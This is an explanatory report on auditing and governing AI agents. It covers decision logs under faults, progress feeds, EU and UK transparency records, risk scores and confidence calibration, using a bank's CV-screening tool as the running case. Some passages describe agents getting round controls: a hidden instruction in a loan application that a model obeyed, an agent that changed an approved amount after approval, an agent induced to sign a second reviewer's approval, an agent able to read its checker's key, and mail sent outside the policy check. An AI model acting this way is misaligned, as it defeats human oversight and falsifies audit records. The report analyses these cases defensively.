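Shaw tested the rule in 70 runs, each lasting 75 seconds at 30 requests per second. Five runs had no fault, and the other 65 tested 13 types of fault five times each. Shaw killed or froze the database, cut or slowed the network connection to it, filled its storage, killed the policy decision point, and disabled the services that hold the rules and counters. A separate checker kept the clients' records of what they had received and compared them with the chain afterwards.

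Of the 155,946 requests, 125,112 received a decision, 29,166 received an error, and 1,668 received no response. The checker found no returned decisions missing from the chain, no duplicates and no phantom records, and every chain passed verification.

A checker that finds no faults may be unable to detect them, so Shaw ran a control with delayed writing, a database setting that confirms a record before it is on disk. Five database crashes lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each run, yet all five chains still verified. This is the same kind of loss as the bank's missing record 3, but caused by an ordinary performance setting, not bad intent. A buyer who is told that a platform's log "verifies" should ask how the database confirms its writes.

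The faults left records of decisions that clients never used. The chain contains the 4,548 decisions that came too late for the client, 287 for requests that got no answer, and one for a request that got an error. A fail-closed client would not have carried out any of these actions. In another test of 17,810 calls through the product's client software, with three types of crash, no fail-closed action ran without a recorded permission. But 65 fail-open actions had two entries each, because the client timed out and wrote a gap marker while the service still recorded its decision. An auditor who adds governed and ungoverned actions together would count these actions twice.

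The number of crashes is a better measure of the sample size than the 125,112 decisions, because loss is only likely around the moment of a crash. In the control, the service returned the lost decisions between 2 milliseconds before and 75 milliseconds after the command that killed the database. There were only five crashes per fault type, or fifteen for the policy decision point itself.

Shaw also ran everything on one laptop that was in ordinary use at the time, and tested a single product whose author also wrote the checker. Shaw did not test a power cut, and the service never had to block a forbidden action during a fault. Most importantly, Shaw assumed an honest operator. The experiment is good evidence that writing the record first protects against accidents, but it does not show whether this would stop a bank from deliberately removing a record.

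### What the guarantee costs

One customer's chain handled a median of 58.5 decisions per second while answering 99% of them within half a second. Across five repetitions, the rate ranged from 19.4 to 63.9. The chain limits throughput because each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so the service adds a customer's records one at a time. Four customers with separate chains had a combined throughput about three times that of one.

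Each write occupied the chain for 13 milliseconds, of which only about 2.5 were spent waiting for the disk. The rest went to communication with the database and computation. With delayed writing, the setting that lost records, throughput was 59.6 decisions per second. The difference from throughput without it was well within the noise, so delayed writing gained almost nothing on this machine.

Shaw cites several related prototypes whose results look very different. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) compared a simple fail-open agent system with one that adds permission checks, a log of planned actions, crash recovery and sealed evidence.

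| Prototype | Weaker setting, per second | Safer setting, per second | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw | 59.6 | 58.5 | Decisions for one customer, 99% within half a second |
| Beshane | 27,193 | About 242 | Signed records of simple policy checks |
| Xu | 319 | 42 | Agent actions on a Linux server |
| Arslan | Not measured | 195,393 | Log entries from 256 simultaneous writers |

These rates can't be used to rank the designs, because the machines differ and a log entry is much less work than a complete decision. A more informative comparison is between Beshane's two settings, where waiting for the disk after every record made the prototype about 112 times slower. Arslan's rate is high partly because many writers share a single wait. Arslan also notes that the test ran in a virtual machine whose disk may have confirmed writes it had not made, so the rate may overstate how fast safe writing is.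 Xu's rate fell to about one-seventh with several safeguards added at once, and the experiment did not measure the effect of each one separately.

The added delay per action is more useful to an organisation choosing a platform. In Janus, a checked and recorded step added a median of 5.4 milliseconds when the system was otherwise idle, and 66 milliseconds with 256 steps running at once. Neither delay would matter to the bank, because its approval verdicts take minutes. Even 58.5 decisions per second would cover five million rejection e-mails a day. An agent that makes thousands of small calls is more likely to reach the limit, especially if the database is far away. Shaw estimates that 3 extra milliseconds per exchange with the database would roughly halve the decision rate.

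Storing a record on one disk may still not be enough. Arslan killed the main log server while it was writing and switched to a standby copy. One of 40 confirmed writes was missing, but the log still passed verification. A bank that relies on a standby should have the software wait until the standby also has the record, which adds further delay.

### What no chain can show

An agent that has the password to the bank's mail server can send a rejection without asking the policy decision point. The log then has no record of the rejection, and the chain has no gap to reveal the omission. Shaw assumes that this does not happen. In Janus, whether it can happen depends on how the agent connects to its tools. A proxy between agent and tool can hold the action until the record exists, but if the agent's own software carries out the action, that software can ignore a refusal. The bank should therefore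 give the mail password only to the proxy and regularly compare the mail server's list of sent messages with the log to find any that bypassed the check and so have no matching permission.

A chain also preserves false entries. Arslan had a language model process fifty invented loan applications for a lender whose limit was 5,000 euros. One application was for 40,000 euros but contained a hidden instruction to report 4,000, which the model followed. Every later check used the smaller amount. When Arslan replaced the step that recommends approval or rejection with one that approved everything, the system paid out 4,000 euros. The signed log accurately recorded the 4,000 euros the model had declared, not the 40,000 in the application.

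Records of human approval can be false in the same way. In an early version of Janus, an agent could request approval for 100 and then change the amount to 1,000,000 before the answer arrived. The system applied the approval to the larger sum, and the audit passed because each record was consistent on its own. Later, an external reviewer got an agent to sign, with its own key, an approval that a rule reserved for a second person, and the audit again found nothing. Arslan has since fixed both faults, but they show how the bank's log could contain a valid signature for a review that never took place.

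Finally, a logged "allow" does not prove that the action ran, and Sharif's second record, written after the action, is missing if the software crashes before writing it. Xu simulated such a crash by stopping the agent system after an action had taken effect but before the system had recorded its completion. The outcome remained unclear in all 100 cases Xu could evaluate when the system could not query the target afterwards, and in none when it could. For a disputed rejection, the mail server's records are therefore better evidence than the governance platform's.

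Mail server logs, by contrast, don't show permissions that nobody used. IETF's *Decision Records* (2026), an individual draft, points out that this is true of any log written only when something happens. An auditor who wants to know what the agent could have done also needs the decision records.

### Who should run the recorder

Sharif's format lets an agent write its own records if its signature is the only evidence of its identity. For better-verified agents, the draft recommends a separate recorder with its own signing key, such as a gateway that carries all the agent's traffic. Sharif argues that an independent recorder has "no incentive to omit or alter records". That may be true where the agent's conduct is concerned, but the bank would usually run both the agent and the recorder, so the recorder offers little protection if the verdict embarrasses the bank.

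Another individual draft on the IETF website goes further and forbids the recorder to let any agent, application or principal (the party the agent works for) suppress its records. An administrator with access to the disk could still delete or alter them. The draft also provides for submitting records to a transparency log, which is more promising if someone else runs the log. Moving the recorder to the platform's vendor would only change who has the conflict of interest, since a vendor whose agent reached a bad verdict also has a reason to get rid of the evidence.

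The bank could reasonably run the recorder itself, through a team that does not report to the recruitment department, and give its auditor the latest hash every day. The agents must not be able to read the recorder's or the reviewers' keys. It is easy to give them this access by mistake. In one of Arslan's test runs, the agent could read the key of the program that was supposed to check it.

Receipts would add protection with little overhead. Beshane's prototype returns a signed receipt with every decision, stating whether the record had been written to disk. The holder can later demand the matching record, and an operator who cannot produce it will have to explain why. The recruitment department, the tool's supplier and a rejected applicant could each keep a receipt.

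### When fail-open is defensible

IETF's *EP Enforcement Point* (2026), also an individual draft, requires conforming implementations to fail closed under uncertainty. This is right for the bank's rejection e-mails, because an applicant who hears a day later loses very little. But blocking also disrupts service. Under most of Shaw's faults, the requests sent while the fault lasted received errors, and these made up a fifth to a quarter of all requests in a run.

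A fail-closed rule prevents unrecorded actions only if the software writes a record before it acts. When Xu caused evidence writes to fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved because the system does not mark an action as finished without evidence. But the system writes that evidence only after contacting the target, so leaving an action unresolved does not undo any effect it has already had.

Fail-open is defensible when blocking an action would do more harm than a gap in the record. Suppose another of the bank's agents freezes payment cards after a suspected theft. If the recorder is down, waiting for it lets the thief keep spending, whereas the bank can easily unfreeze a card frozen by mistake. Fail-open also makes sense when the platform only observes actions and does not block them.

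Even then, the gap marker must be on disk before the action runs, and a person has to read the markers afterwards. The bank should also limit how many actions can run this way, because otherwise anyone who can disable the recorder can act without a decision on record. Disabling it may not be hard, since decisions stopped within seconds in Shaw's tests once the evidence storage was nearly full. The marker is also weaker evidence than a decision record, because the client writes it about itself, and Shaw did not test whether markers survive a client crash.

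The least defensible system is one that proceeds when it can't record evidence and leaves no marker of the gap. Shaw cites the operators of a company gateway for language models, who reported that their first audit queue had silently lost data in production. Xu concludes that an explicit policy should set whether a system stops or proceeds without evidence. The bank's policy should name the person who made that choice, just as the record names the person who set the limit for the gap between men and women.

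## Publishing progress and results

While the bank's agents work on the CV-screening tool, the recruitment department wants to know when it will get an answer, and the reviewer needs to know when her turn comes. Platforms usually provide this information through progress events, short messages that show which stage an open case has reached.

### How a progress feed works

When an agent finishes a step, it emits an event. A message service, often called a broker, passes a copy to every program subscribed to events of that kind. A dashboard updates the status of the case, the reviewer's work list gains an entry, and the verdict agent starts once it has received events from both the document agent and the testing agent. The agents don't need any information about the subscribers, so the bank can add a subscriber without changing the agents.

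The invented case could pass through these stages on 9 November:

| Stage | Progress event | Owner | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 13:50, request registered | Governance desk | Recruitment, supplier, risk department |
| Evidence gathered | 14:18, technical description, pages 1–38 of 52 | Governance desk | The same, so that someone can supply what is missing |
| Tests run | 14:32, ranking test finished | Head of model risk | Risk department, but not the supplier, which could tune the tool to the test |
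| Provisional verdict | 14:41, verdict stored | Head of model risk | Platform staff; the reviewer only after recording her own view, since the verdict could sway her |
| Awaiting review | 14:41, case in the queue | Duty manager, risk department | Recruitment and the reviewer, without the verdict |
| Final | 16:05, approved with conditions | Reviewer k-031 | Recruitment, supplier, auditor, and the software that switches the tool on |
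| Appealed | 1 December, complaint from an applicant | A second reviewer | The applicant, recruitment, risk department, auditor |

The message can contain just an event identifier, the case number, the stage, the time, the owner and a link to the log. Anyone who opens the link has to pass the log's access check, so many people can follow the case without receiving the evidence.

### When the feed and the log disagree

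Messages go missing when a network connection fails or a dashboard is offline. They arrive twice when the broker gets no acknowledgement and sends them again. They can also arrive out of order, so a dashboard receives "final" before "awaiting review" and shows a decided case as open.

The worst fault occurs when the platform publishes a verdict but crashes before storing it. The recruitment team sees "final, approved" and switches the tool on, and an auditor later finds no record of the approval.

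The remedy is to write each event to the log first and publish only from the log, as Shaw's policy decision point does with its answers. A small program, the relay, reads the log in order, sends each event to the broker and records its position. It can send only what is already in the log, so nobody receives a verdict that the log lacks, as long as the log's writes survive a crash. If the relay crashes after sending an event but before recording that it did so, it sends the event again when it restarts.

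Log-first publishing therefore produces some repeated messages, and subscribers need a unique identifier on each event to recognise the repeats. The EU's public database of content-moderation decisions, described below, uses this method for incoming records. Under the European Commission's *API and Schema*, each online platform gives every record its own identifier. A platform that does not receive the reply "201 Created" must assume that the record was not stored and send it again. If the database did store the record but the reply was lost, it refuses the second copy and returns the first. Platforms can send up to 100 records at once, but the database rejects the whole batch if any record is invalid, so software that ignores the replies could lose 99 valid records.

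Sequence numbers let subscribers detect missing events and put events in order. A dashboard that has event 5 of a case and receives event 7 can fetch event 6 from the log. Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance* describes such a counter in an agent platform built around a message broker. The count restarts at 1 whenever a program restarts, so each audit event also carries a random identifier for that run of the program. If the last events before a crash are lost, the numbers show no gap, as with a truncated hash chain. Subscribers should therefore regularly compare their latest number with the latest in the log.

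An ordinary configuration choice in Solace can also distort a feed. The software logs a warning when it refuses access to a tool, but only a debugging message when it permits access. An operator who suppresses debugging messages to save space would therefore record only the refusals. Operators can also switch off audit logging for a component, which then continues to check access without recording anything.

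If the bank discovers that the testing agent used release 4.1 of the tool instead of 4.2, it should publish a correction as a new event that identifies the old one and gives the reason. Editing the old event would leave everyone who had already received it with the wrong version and no sign of a change. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, followed the same principle when it published its *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) on 1 April and kept the February original available beside it.

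### Traccia as a worked example

Traccia, the governance platform that Naik and colleagues describe, builds its records on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. The basic unit is a span, which records the start, end, status and details of one operation. The spans from one request form a tree called a trace. In the bank's case, the approval request would be the root, with branches for reading the technical description, running the ranking test and reaching the verdict. When an agent calls a program on another server, it passes on the trace's identifier so the tree stays connected.

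A library inside the agent's program creates the spans, masks personal data that matches certain patterns and sends the result to the platform. The platform assembles the tree, calculates costs and raises an alert if a run exceeds a limit on spending, retries, duration, text processed or errors. Compliance officers review a queue of flagged traces and approve or reject each one with comments. The platform can then export its policy settings, run history, incidents and reviews as one file with a hash.

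Naik and colleagues demonstrate this with a loan-approval assistant. One check screens for attempts to manipulate the model and can block a request before it reaches the model. Another masks details such as e-mail addresses. After the model makes a recommendation, the software adds a risk class and hashes of the input and output to the trace, and the officer's later decision is linked to the same trace. Traccia also reports model calls that ran without any safety check, which an ordinary log would not show.

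Such tracing is a good basis for a progress display and for investigating a disputed case, but a weaker one for an audit trail, because engineers designed it to monitor software, where missing data is usually tolerable. Many installations keep only a sample of traces, and Traccia's start-up routine sets a default sampling rate, so a bank would have to make sure the rate covers every verdict. Traccia also limits nesting to ten levels by default, so a trace may omit work that agents delegate below that level.

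The dashboard may also fail to show a test that hangs halfway, because OpenTelemetry software normally sends a span when the operation ends. The bank therefore needs a separate event when each stage begins. Traccia's monitoring also examines completed spans. Naik and colleagues call the current system mostly "observe and alert" and leave wider blocking of agents' operations to future work.

The hash on the exported file can't reveal a span that never reached the platform. Traccia also deletes raw traces on a schedule that depends on the customer's billing plan, but keeps the reviews in a separate database. Once the traces are deleted, the bank could prove that an officer approved a trace, but not what it contained. The bank should therefore write verdicts and the evidence behind them to its own event log, and use the traces as a supplement.

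### What live progress adds, and what it risks

In the bank's case, the event at 14:18 shows that the document agent stopped at page 38 of 52. Someone at the supplier could notice this 23 minutes before the agents reach a verdict, whereas an outsider reading the finished record might find it months later. But to act on the warning, the supplier needs a contact at the bank with the authority to stop the run, and the agents must obey the stop command. Traccia's automatic limits would not help, because an agent that skips 14 pages uses less time and money.

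The feed also shows delays. The case waited 67 minutes before the reviewer opened it, and the duty manager is the person to ask why. If no stage had a named owner, a case could sit under "awaiting review" for three weeks with nobody responsible. However, showing waiting times on a public screen may push reviewers to hurry.

Provisional verdicts create a more serious risk. A recruitment manager who sees "approve" at 14:41 may tell the supplier to start the installation, and an agent subscribed to the same event may start it within milliseconds. The reviewer would then be deciding whether to reverse an installation that has already started. The software that switches the tool on should act only on a final verdict, after checking it against the log.

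A feed can also leak confidential data, since every subscriber may store its own copy. Pattern matching catches an e-mail address but will probably miss a phrase like "the only woman on the firm's board in 2019". Solace leaves prompts, model responses and tool arguments out of its audit events, which is safer but leaves auditors with the same gap as GitLab's sparser records. The bank can instead publish short messages and keep the details in a protected log.

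Finally, people can mistake activity on a dashboard for scrutiny. The "tests run" stage turns green whether the agent tested 400 CVs or four. The bank could reduce this risk by showing the size and result of the test to people allowed to see them, and by marking stages that no person has examined.

### Notice to the affected person

Applicants see none of this. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, provides a model for telling people about decisions that affect them. Article 17 requires a hosting service that removes or restricts a user's content to send the user a statement of reasons. According to *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), the statement must cover the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the legal or contractual ground, why the content falls under that ground, and the options for redress.

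A similar notice from the bank would tell a rejected applicant that the tool had ranked her, which criteria counted against her, whether a recruiter had read her application and where to complain. She may or may not have a legal right to such an explanation.

The number of appeals gives some idea of how widely people use these notices. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* cites Commission figures from February 2026 showing that users filed 165 million appeals through platforms' internal systems in two years, and that platforms reversed 30% of the appealed decisions, or about 50 million. The error rate across all moderation decisions may differ, because users choose which ones to appeal. But the reversals are strong evidence that a complaint channel can correct errors that the original process missed.

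The completeness of the notices is much harder to study, because they go to individual users. Researchers have mostly worked with the public copies.

### The EU database of statements of reasons

Online platforms must also send each statement to the Commission's public database after removing personal data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the database omits the redress options, which the Commission considers relevant only to the recipient, and the moderated content itself. An outsider can therefore see which rule a platform applied but cannot check whether the post broke it. Statements stay searchable for six months and downloadable for 18, then move to an internal archive.

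A 2026 copy of the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* lists 3.8 billion statements over six months, or about 21 million a day, from 367 active platforms. Platforms labelled 43% of the decisions as fully automated. *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly*, an independent compilation of the data, shows that a few marketplaces dominate these totals, so we can learn little about social media from them. Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month.

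The most useful check of accuracy is *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026), which compares 630 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted for the second half of 2025 with the totals in the platforms' own transparency reports. The two should roughly agree, since they describe the same decisions.

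| Decisions | In the database | In the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, on its own initiative | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Snapchat, on its own initiative | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| YouTube without advertisements, on its own initiative | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat, after notices of illegal content | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |

The first three rows cover breaches of the platforms' terms and conditions. The sources conflict, and the comparison doesn't show which is right. The platforms may count differently, and the comparison would miss any decision absent from both sources.

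The law requires platforms to submit statements "without undue delay". LinkedIn and Snapchat typically did so on the day of the decision, but the median delay was 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X. X submitted nothing on 52 days. Some labels were implausible. X marked nearly all its decisions as made without automation, although it usually made them on the day the content appeared. It also classified almost all the content as synthetic media. Facebook and Instagram labelled no decision as fully automated, but they described extensive automated moderation in their own reports.

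In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) examined 1.58 billion statements from the months around the 2024 European elections and found that gaps and inconsistencies from the database's first months had persisted. They saw no meaningful change in moderation around the elections, but could not tell whether the platforms had changed nothing or the database's format had hidden the changes.

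*Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier research that found platforms seldom filled in optional fields and recommended making more fields compulsory. Brandes's study suggests that this would help only partly. He drew 25 statements from 25 platforms, had a language model grade them and checked the grades himself. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule, even though the format has a field for that explanation. Under a stricter reading, the number rises to 24. The exception was a statement about a browser extension that requested two named permissions it did not use.

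Some entries in compulsory fields contained no information. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", as the facts of the case. Another stated that it had copied the date of the decision into the field for the content's date so that it could upload the statement. The sample is small, and 23 of the statements come from a single day, so the proportions are rough. But the examples show that software which checks for empty fields will accept useless entries. The bank would need someone to read a sample of its own records to find out whether they explain anything.

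### The UK transparency standard

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) covers whole tools, so its records are closer to the bank's approval verdict than to a decision about one applicant. According to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), each record has a short public summary and a longer part on how the tool works, its purpose and its impact. A record can show a person that a department uses a tool, but not what the tool did in her case. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows organisations to withhold information that could, for example, endanger safety, harm commercial interests or help people game the system.

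The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) became mandatory for central government departments in February 2024. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them less than a year old. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website, reports 125 by spring 2026. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) counted 133 in summer 2026.

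It is hard to say what share of the government's tools this represents. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by December 2025 departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified as of March that year. The claim excludes arm's-length bodies (public organisations that operate at some distance from ministers) and depends on the departments' own lists. Das and Guha compared the UK records with 135 British entries in a Europe-wide tracker and could match only six. The sources define and name systems differently, so the other 129 are not necessarily missing from the UK register. Still, the small overlap is a reason not to treat either source as a full inventory.

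The individual UK records were almost entirely filled in for the fields that Das and Guha compared, but a full record can be out of date. In 2022, Hampshire and Thames Valley Police published a record for a tool that would help officers grade the risk of future domestic abuse. In it, they listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before deployment. Pi and colleagues found that by 2025 the police had put the tool on hold without adding the assessment or updating the record. The researchers learned of the pause only from other sources.

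No outside body verifies ATRS records, and organisations face no formal penalty for failing to update them. Each organisation names a senior official responsible for accuracy, but decides for itself which changes are substantial enough to require an update. Pi and colleagues cite a House of Lords report that called for regular checks and some form of penalty for missing or incomplete entries.

A bank that published a similar record could avoid the police record's main fault by linking it to the event log. If the risk department suspended the CV-screening tool, the platform would use the same event to notify recruitment to stop using the tool and to update its public status. The impact assessment would still need a named owner and a deadline, so that the platform could log an event if the assessment was missing.

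## What a risk level and a confidence score measure

The bank's platform attached two grades to its verdict on the CV-screening tool, "risk medium" and "confidence 0.86". The risk level measures how much harm is at stake, and the confidence score measures how likely the verdict is to be right. Either can be high or low regardless of the other, as four possible verdicts on CV software show.

| | Confidence 0.95 | Confidence 0.55 |
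|---|---|---|
| High risk: the tool rejects applicants by itself | "Approve": a test with 4,000 CVs found no gap between groups | "Approve": the test found no gap, but the agent read only 38 of the description's 52 pages |
| Low risk: the tool only converts CVs to a common layout | "Approve": all 400 sample CVs kept their text | "Approve": a few CVs came out garbled, and repeated runs disagree on whether that matters |

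The high-confidence approval of the tool that rejects people may still deserve more attention than the low-confidence approval of the layout tool. If the first tool turns away 20,000 applicants a year, a 5% chance that its approval is wrong is serious, whereas a recruiter can repair a garbled CV in a minute. More testing can resolve doubt about a verdict, but to reduce the risk from a dangerous tool, the bank has to limit what it may do. If a platform merges the two grades into one number, reviewers can't tell from that number which problem a case has.

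The harm from an error also depends on the kind of error. Applicants lose jobs if the platform approves a bad tool, whereas the recruitment department only loses some time if it rejects a good one. A risk level that describes only the tool does not account for this difference.

The law can add another grade. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so the bank's tool is high-risk in law even though the platform graded it medium. The two grades need not contradict each other, because the legal category depends on the tool's purpose, while the bank's grade includes an estimate of how likely the harm is. But a lower grade from the bank doesn't reduce its legal duties. Conversely, an agent that moves money between the bank's own accounts could ruin the bank even though Annex III doesn't list it. The record should therefore have a separate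 field for each grade, or a reviewer who sees "medium" may assume that the lighter rules apply.

### How platforms grade risk

A legal category is the easiest kind of risk level to audit, because an outsider only has to compare the tool's purpose with a list. It is also coarse, so a tool that ranks five applicants for one vacancy falls into the same category as one that ranks 20,000 a year.

A grid makes finer distinctions. An assessor rates severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two ratings. Suppose the bank rates its tool 4 for severity and 2 for likelihood, and classes scores from 5 to 12 as medium risk. The tool scores 8, which is medium. A tool with severity 2 and likelihood 4 gets the same score, although frequent minor harm is a different problem from rare serious harm. Multiplying the ratings also treats them as quantities when they are only ranks, and a severity of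 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 2.

Likelihood needs a unit too. If the tool wrongly pushes one qualified applicant in 1,000 down the list, the harm is improbable for any one person, but with 20,000 applicants a year it happens about 20 times. An assessor rating likelihood per applicant would enter a 1, and one rating it per year would enter a 5. Both would be following the grid correctly unless the bank has specified the unit.

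Some platforms for AI agents use point scores borrowed from computer security. Huang, Lambros and colleagues (2025), in *AAGATE*, describe an open-source platform that grades warning signals from 0 to 10 and chooses a response. The grades come from AIVSS, a scoring system by OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. In the 2025 version, an assessor starts with a base score for the technical flaw, taken from CVSS, the standard system for grading software vulnerabilities. The assessor then adds up an agent score, with 0, 0.5 or 1 point for each of ten traits that could make the flaw worse, such as autonomy, tool use and memory. The formula averages the two:

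risk score = (base score + agent score) / 2 × threat multiplier

The threat multiplier reflects whether a working attack exists and is 0.97 by default.

Huang and colleagues give two examples. An agent that misuses its tools has a base score of 9.4 and an agent score of 8.5, which give an overall score of 8.7. The platform isolates the agent, revokes its credentials and opens a top-priority incident. A suspicious software component has a base score of 9.3 but an agent score of 1.0, which give an overall score of 5.0. The platform tracks the problem, patches it and notifies the owner. The score is not the only reason for the milder response, because the platform's decision tree also uses the chance of exploitation and the size of the impact.

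The 5.0 still shows how averaging can hide a severe item. In OWASP's scenario, an attacker slips malicious code into an open-source library and gains complete control of the computer as soon as the agent starts. The base score is 9.3, which is critical, but the agent score is low because the attack doesn't depend on anything the agent can do. The average is 5.15, and the multiplier brings it to 5.0. OWASP classed this as "medium", even though the attacker gains the same control of the computer however simple the agent is.

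OWASP's 2025 document defended this result as a correct moderation of the base score. The next version abandoned the average. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates it to 19 March 2026. In the OWASP document for version 0.8, the agent's traits can only add to the base score:

uplift = (10 − base score) × (agent points / 10) × threat multiplier

risk score = (base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

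The library attack now scores 9.7, which is rated "critical". The assessors also raised the agent's points from 1.0 to 6.5, but that explains little of the change, because the new formula would still give 9.4 with 1.0. OWASP now tells users not to average scores across findings, since the scores are ranks, and to treat a 9.4 and a 9.7 as equally urgent.

The new formula rates OWASP's ten worked examples so highly that the grade does little to help a security team decide what to fix first. Seven are critical and three are high, whereas the 2025 version rated four high, five medium and one low. The examples assume weak safeguards. If an assessor judges the safeguards to be strong, the mitigation factor of 0.67 lowers the library attack to 6.5, which is medium again. OWASP calls that factor provisional and wants to adjust it as organisations report how well their safeguards work. Until then,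 one person's opinion of the safeguards can move a case by two grades, so the record should include who held that opinion and the evidence for it.

The agent score also depends on the audit trail. Points for opacity raise an agent's risk score. An agent gets no points if an outsider can fully trace its decisions and a full point if its decisions are untraceable.

The bank faces the same choice between averaging and other methods when it combines grades for different kinds of harm. Suppose the CV-screening tool gets 1 out of 5 for security, 1 for privacy, 2 for reliability and 5 for discrimination. The average is 2.25 and the maximum is 5. The maximum keeps the discrimination problem visible, but it can't distinguish this tool from one with a 5 in every category, and a single overcautious assessor can determine the result. Whichever method the bank uses, it should keep all four grades in the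 record.

### Why the risk of an action depends on earlier steps

A grade for a whole tool is a poor measure of the risk of a single action, because that risk depends on what the agent has already done. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an e-mail outside the organisation. Either step is harmless by itself, but in this order the agent may be leaking what it read, and a check of one step at a time will miss this.

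They therefore define each rule as a function of four inputs:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent with its registered details, P is the path of steps it has taken so far, s* is the action it now proposes, and Σ is a shared record of what all the organisation's agents have done. The result is meant to be the probability that the action would break the rule. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and always returns 0 or 1. It therefore lets an agent with permission to read the database and send e-mail do both, in any order.

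One of their sample rules covers data exports. If the proposed action sends something outside the organization, the score is the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, divided by the scale's maximum. For all other actions, the score is 0. Suppose the bank grades sensitivity from 0 to 5, with 3 for a CV and 5 for a medical note from an applicant who needs an adjusted interview. If the screening tool e-mails the supplier before reading anything, the score is 0. After it reads a CV, the score is 0.6, and after it reads the medical note, the score is 1, even if the e-mail is identical each time.

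The shared record matters when several agents are involved. For example, a financial firm may have to keep its traders from learning what its advisers know about pending deals. If an adviser's agent has read about a deal and then passes a task to a trader's agent, the two may together breach this information barrier even if each acts within its own permissions.

Checking every rule against a long path would be slow, so Kaptein and colleagues propose keeping a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity so far, the number of steps, and whether a person has approved anything. The rules always return the same result for the same inputs, so an auditor can recompute a score later if the log holds the path, the proposed action and the state of the shared record at the time of scoring, and not just the e-mail.

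A running value can also discard too much information. Their sample rule for high-risk agents blocks an external action unless a human approval appears somewhere in the path. Read literally, the rule would let an approval for a harmless message at 10:00 also cover a message with medical data at 10:05. The bank should tie each approval to one specific action.

To combine several rules, the framework calculates the probability that the action breaks at least one of them:

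v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…

With scores of 0.5 and 0.2, this formula gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. The average would be 0.35, which is below the higher score. The formula's result is never below the highest score, so it avoids the fault in OWASP's old method. But it is only correct if the rules are independent. If the bank has two rules that detect the same leak, each with a score of 0.5, the formula gives 0.75 although there is only one danger.

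The scores also look more exact than they are. The 0.6 for an e-mail sent after reading a CV is a ratio of two sensitivity labels, and nobody has checked whether 60% of such e-mails break the rule. Kaptein and colleagues list risk calibration as an open problem. Their paper is conceptual and contains no experiments, and at least two of its three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a vendor. The database example is still enough to establish that order matters.

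### Where a confidence score comes from

Platforms can obtain a confidence score in several ways.

Asking the model for a confidence score along with its verdict takes the least computation. It needs only one run and works with any model. But *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the score may partly reflect the prompt's wording or the model's habit of following instructions, rather than its underlying uncertainty.

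A language model writes text in small pieces, called tokens, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. If the probability of "approve" is 0.86 at the point where the verdict agent states its conclusion, the platform can use 0.86 as its confidence score. Many commercial suppliers don't provide access to these probabilities. The probabilities also measure how well a word fits the text before it, so if the agent has just written three paragraphs in favour of the tool, "approve" is almost certain to follow, even if its arguments are weak.

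The bank's platform uses agreement, the share of its 50 repeated runs that gave the same verdict. Agreement measures only consistency, and computing it costs 50 times as much as one run.

A platform can also have a second model judge the work of the model that reached the verdict. In AAGATE, a separate monitoring agent re-evaluates the actions of each high-risk agent, and a critical alert from the monitor cuts off that agent's network access. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that asking the assessing model to look for bugs gave the best-calibrated estimates. A second model adds information only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first model's, and someone has to check its scores too.

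These methods can give very different numbers for the same verdict, so scores of 0.86 from two platforms may not be comparable.

### Calibration and expected calibration error

An auditor can read a confidence score as a probability only if it is calibrated, and the usual summary of how far it falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). The auditor sorts past verdicts into groups, or bins, with similar confidence, and calculates:

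ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × | average confidence in bin b − share correct in bin b |

Here n is the number of verdicts and n_b is the number in bin b. Suppose an auditor has checked 1,000 past verdicts from a platform:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 800 | 90% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, so the platform's confidence is off by 8 percentage points on average. The error is larger at a score of 0.70, where verdicts are correct no more than half the time.

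The ECE depends on how the auditor bins the verdicts. Suppose that 90% of the 200 doubtful verdicts had been correct. The platform would then be underconfident about those verdicts and overconfident about the other 800, and the ECE would still be 0.08. But if the auditor put all 1,000 verdicts into a single bin, the two errors would cancel out. The average confidence would be 0.90, the share correct would be 90%, and the ECE would be zero. A vendor that advertises a low ECE should therefore publish its bins. Errors can also cancel out across types of case, for example if the platform is overconfident about recruitment tools and underconfident about chatbots.

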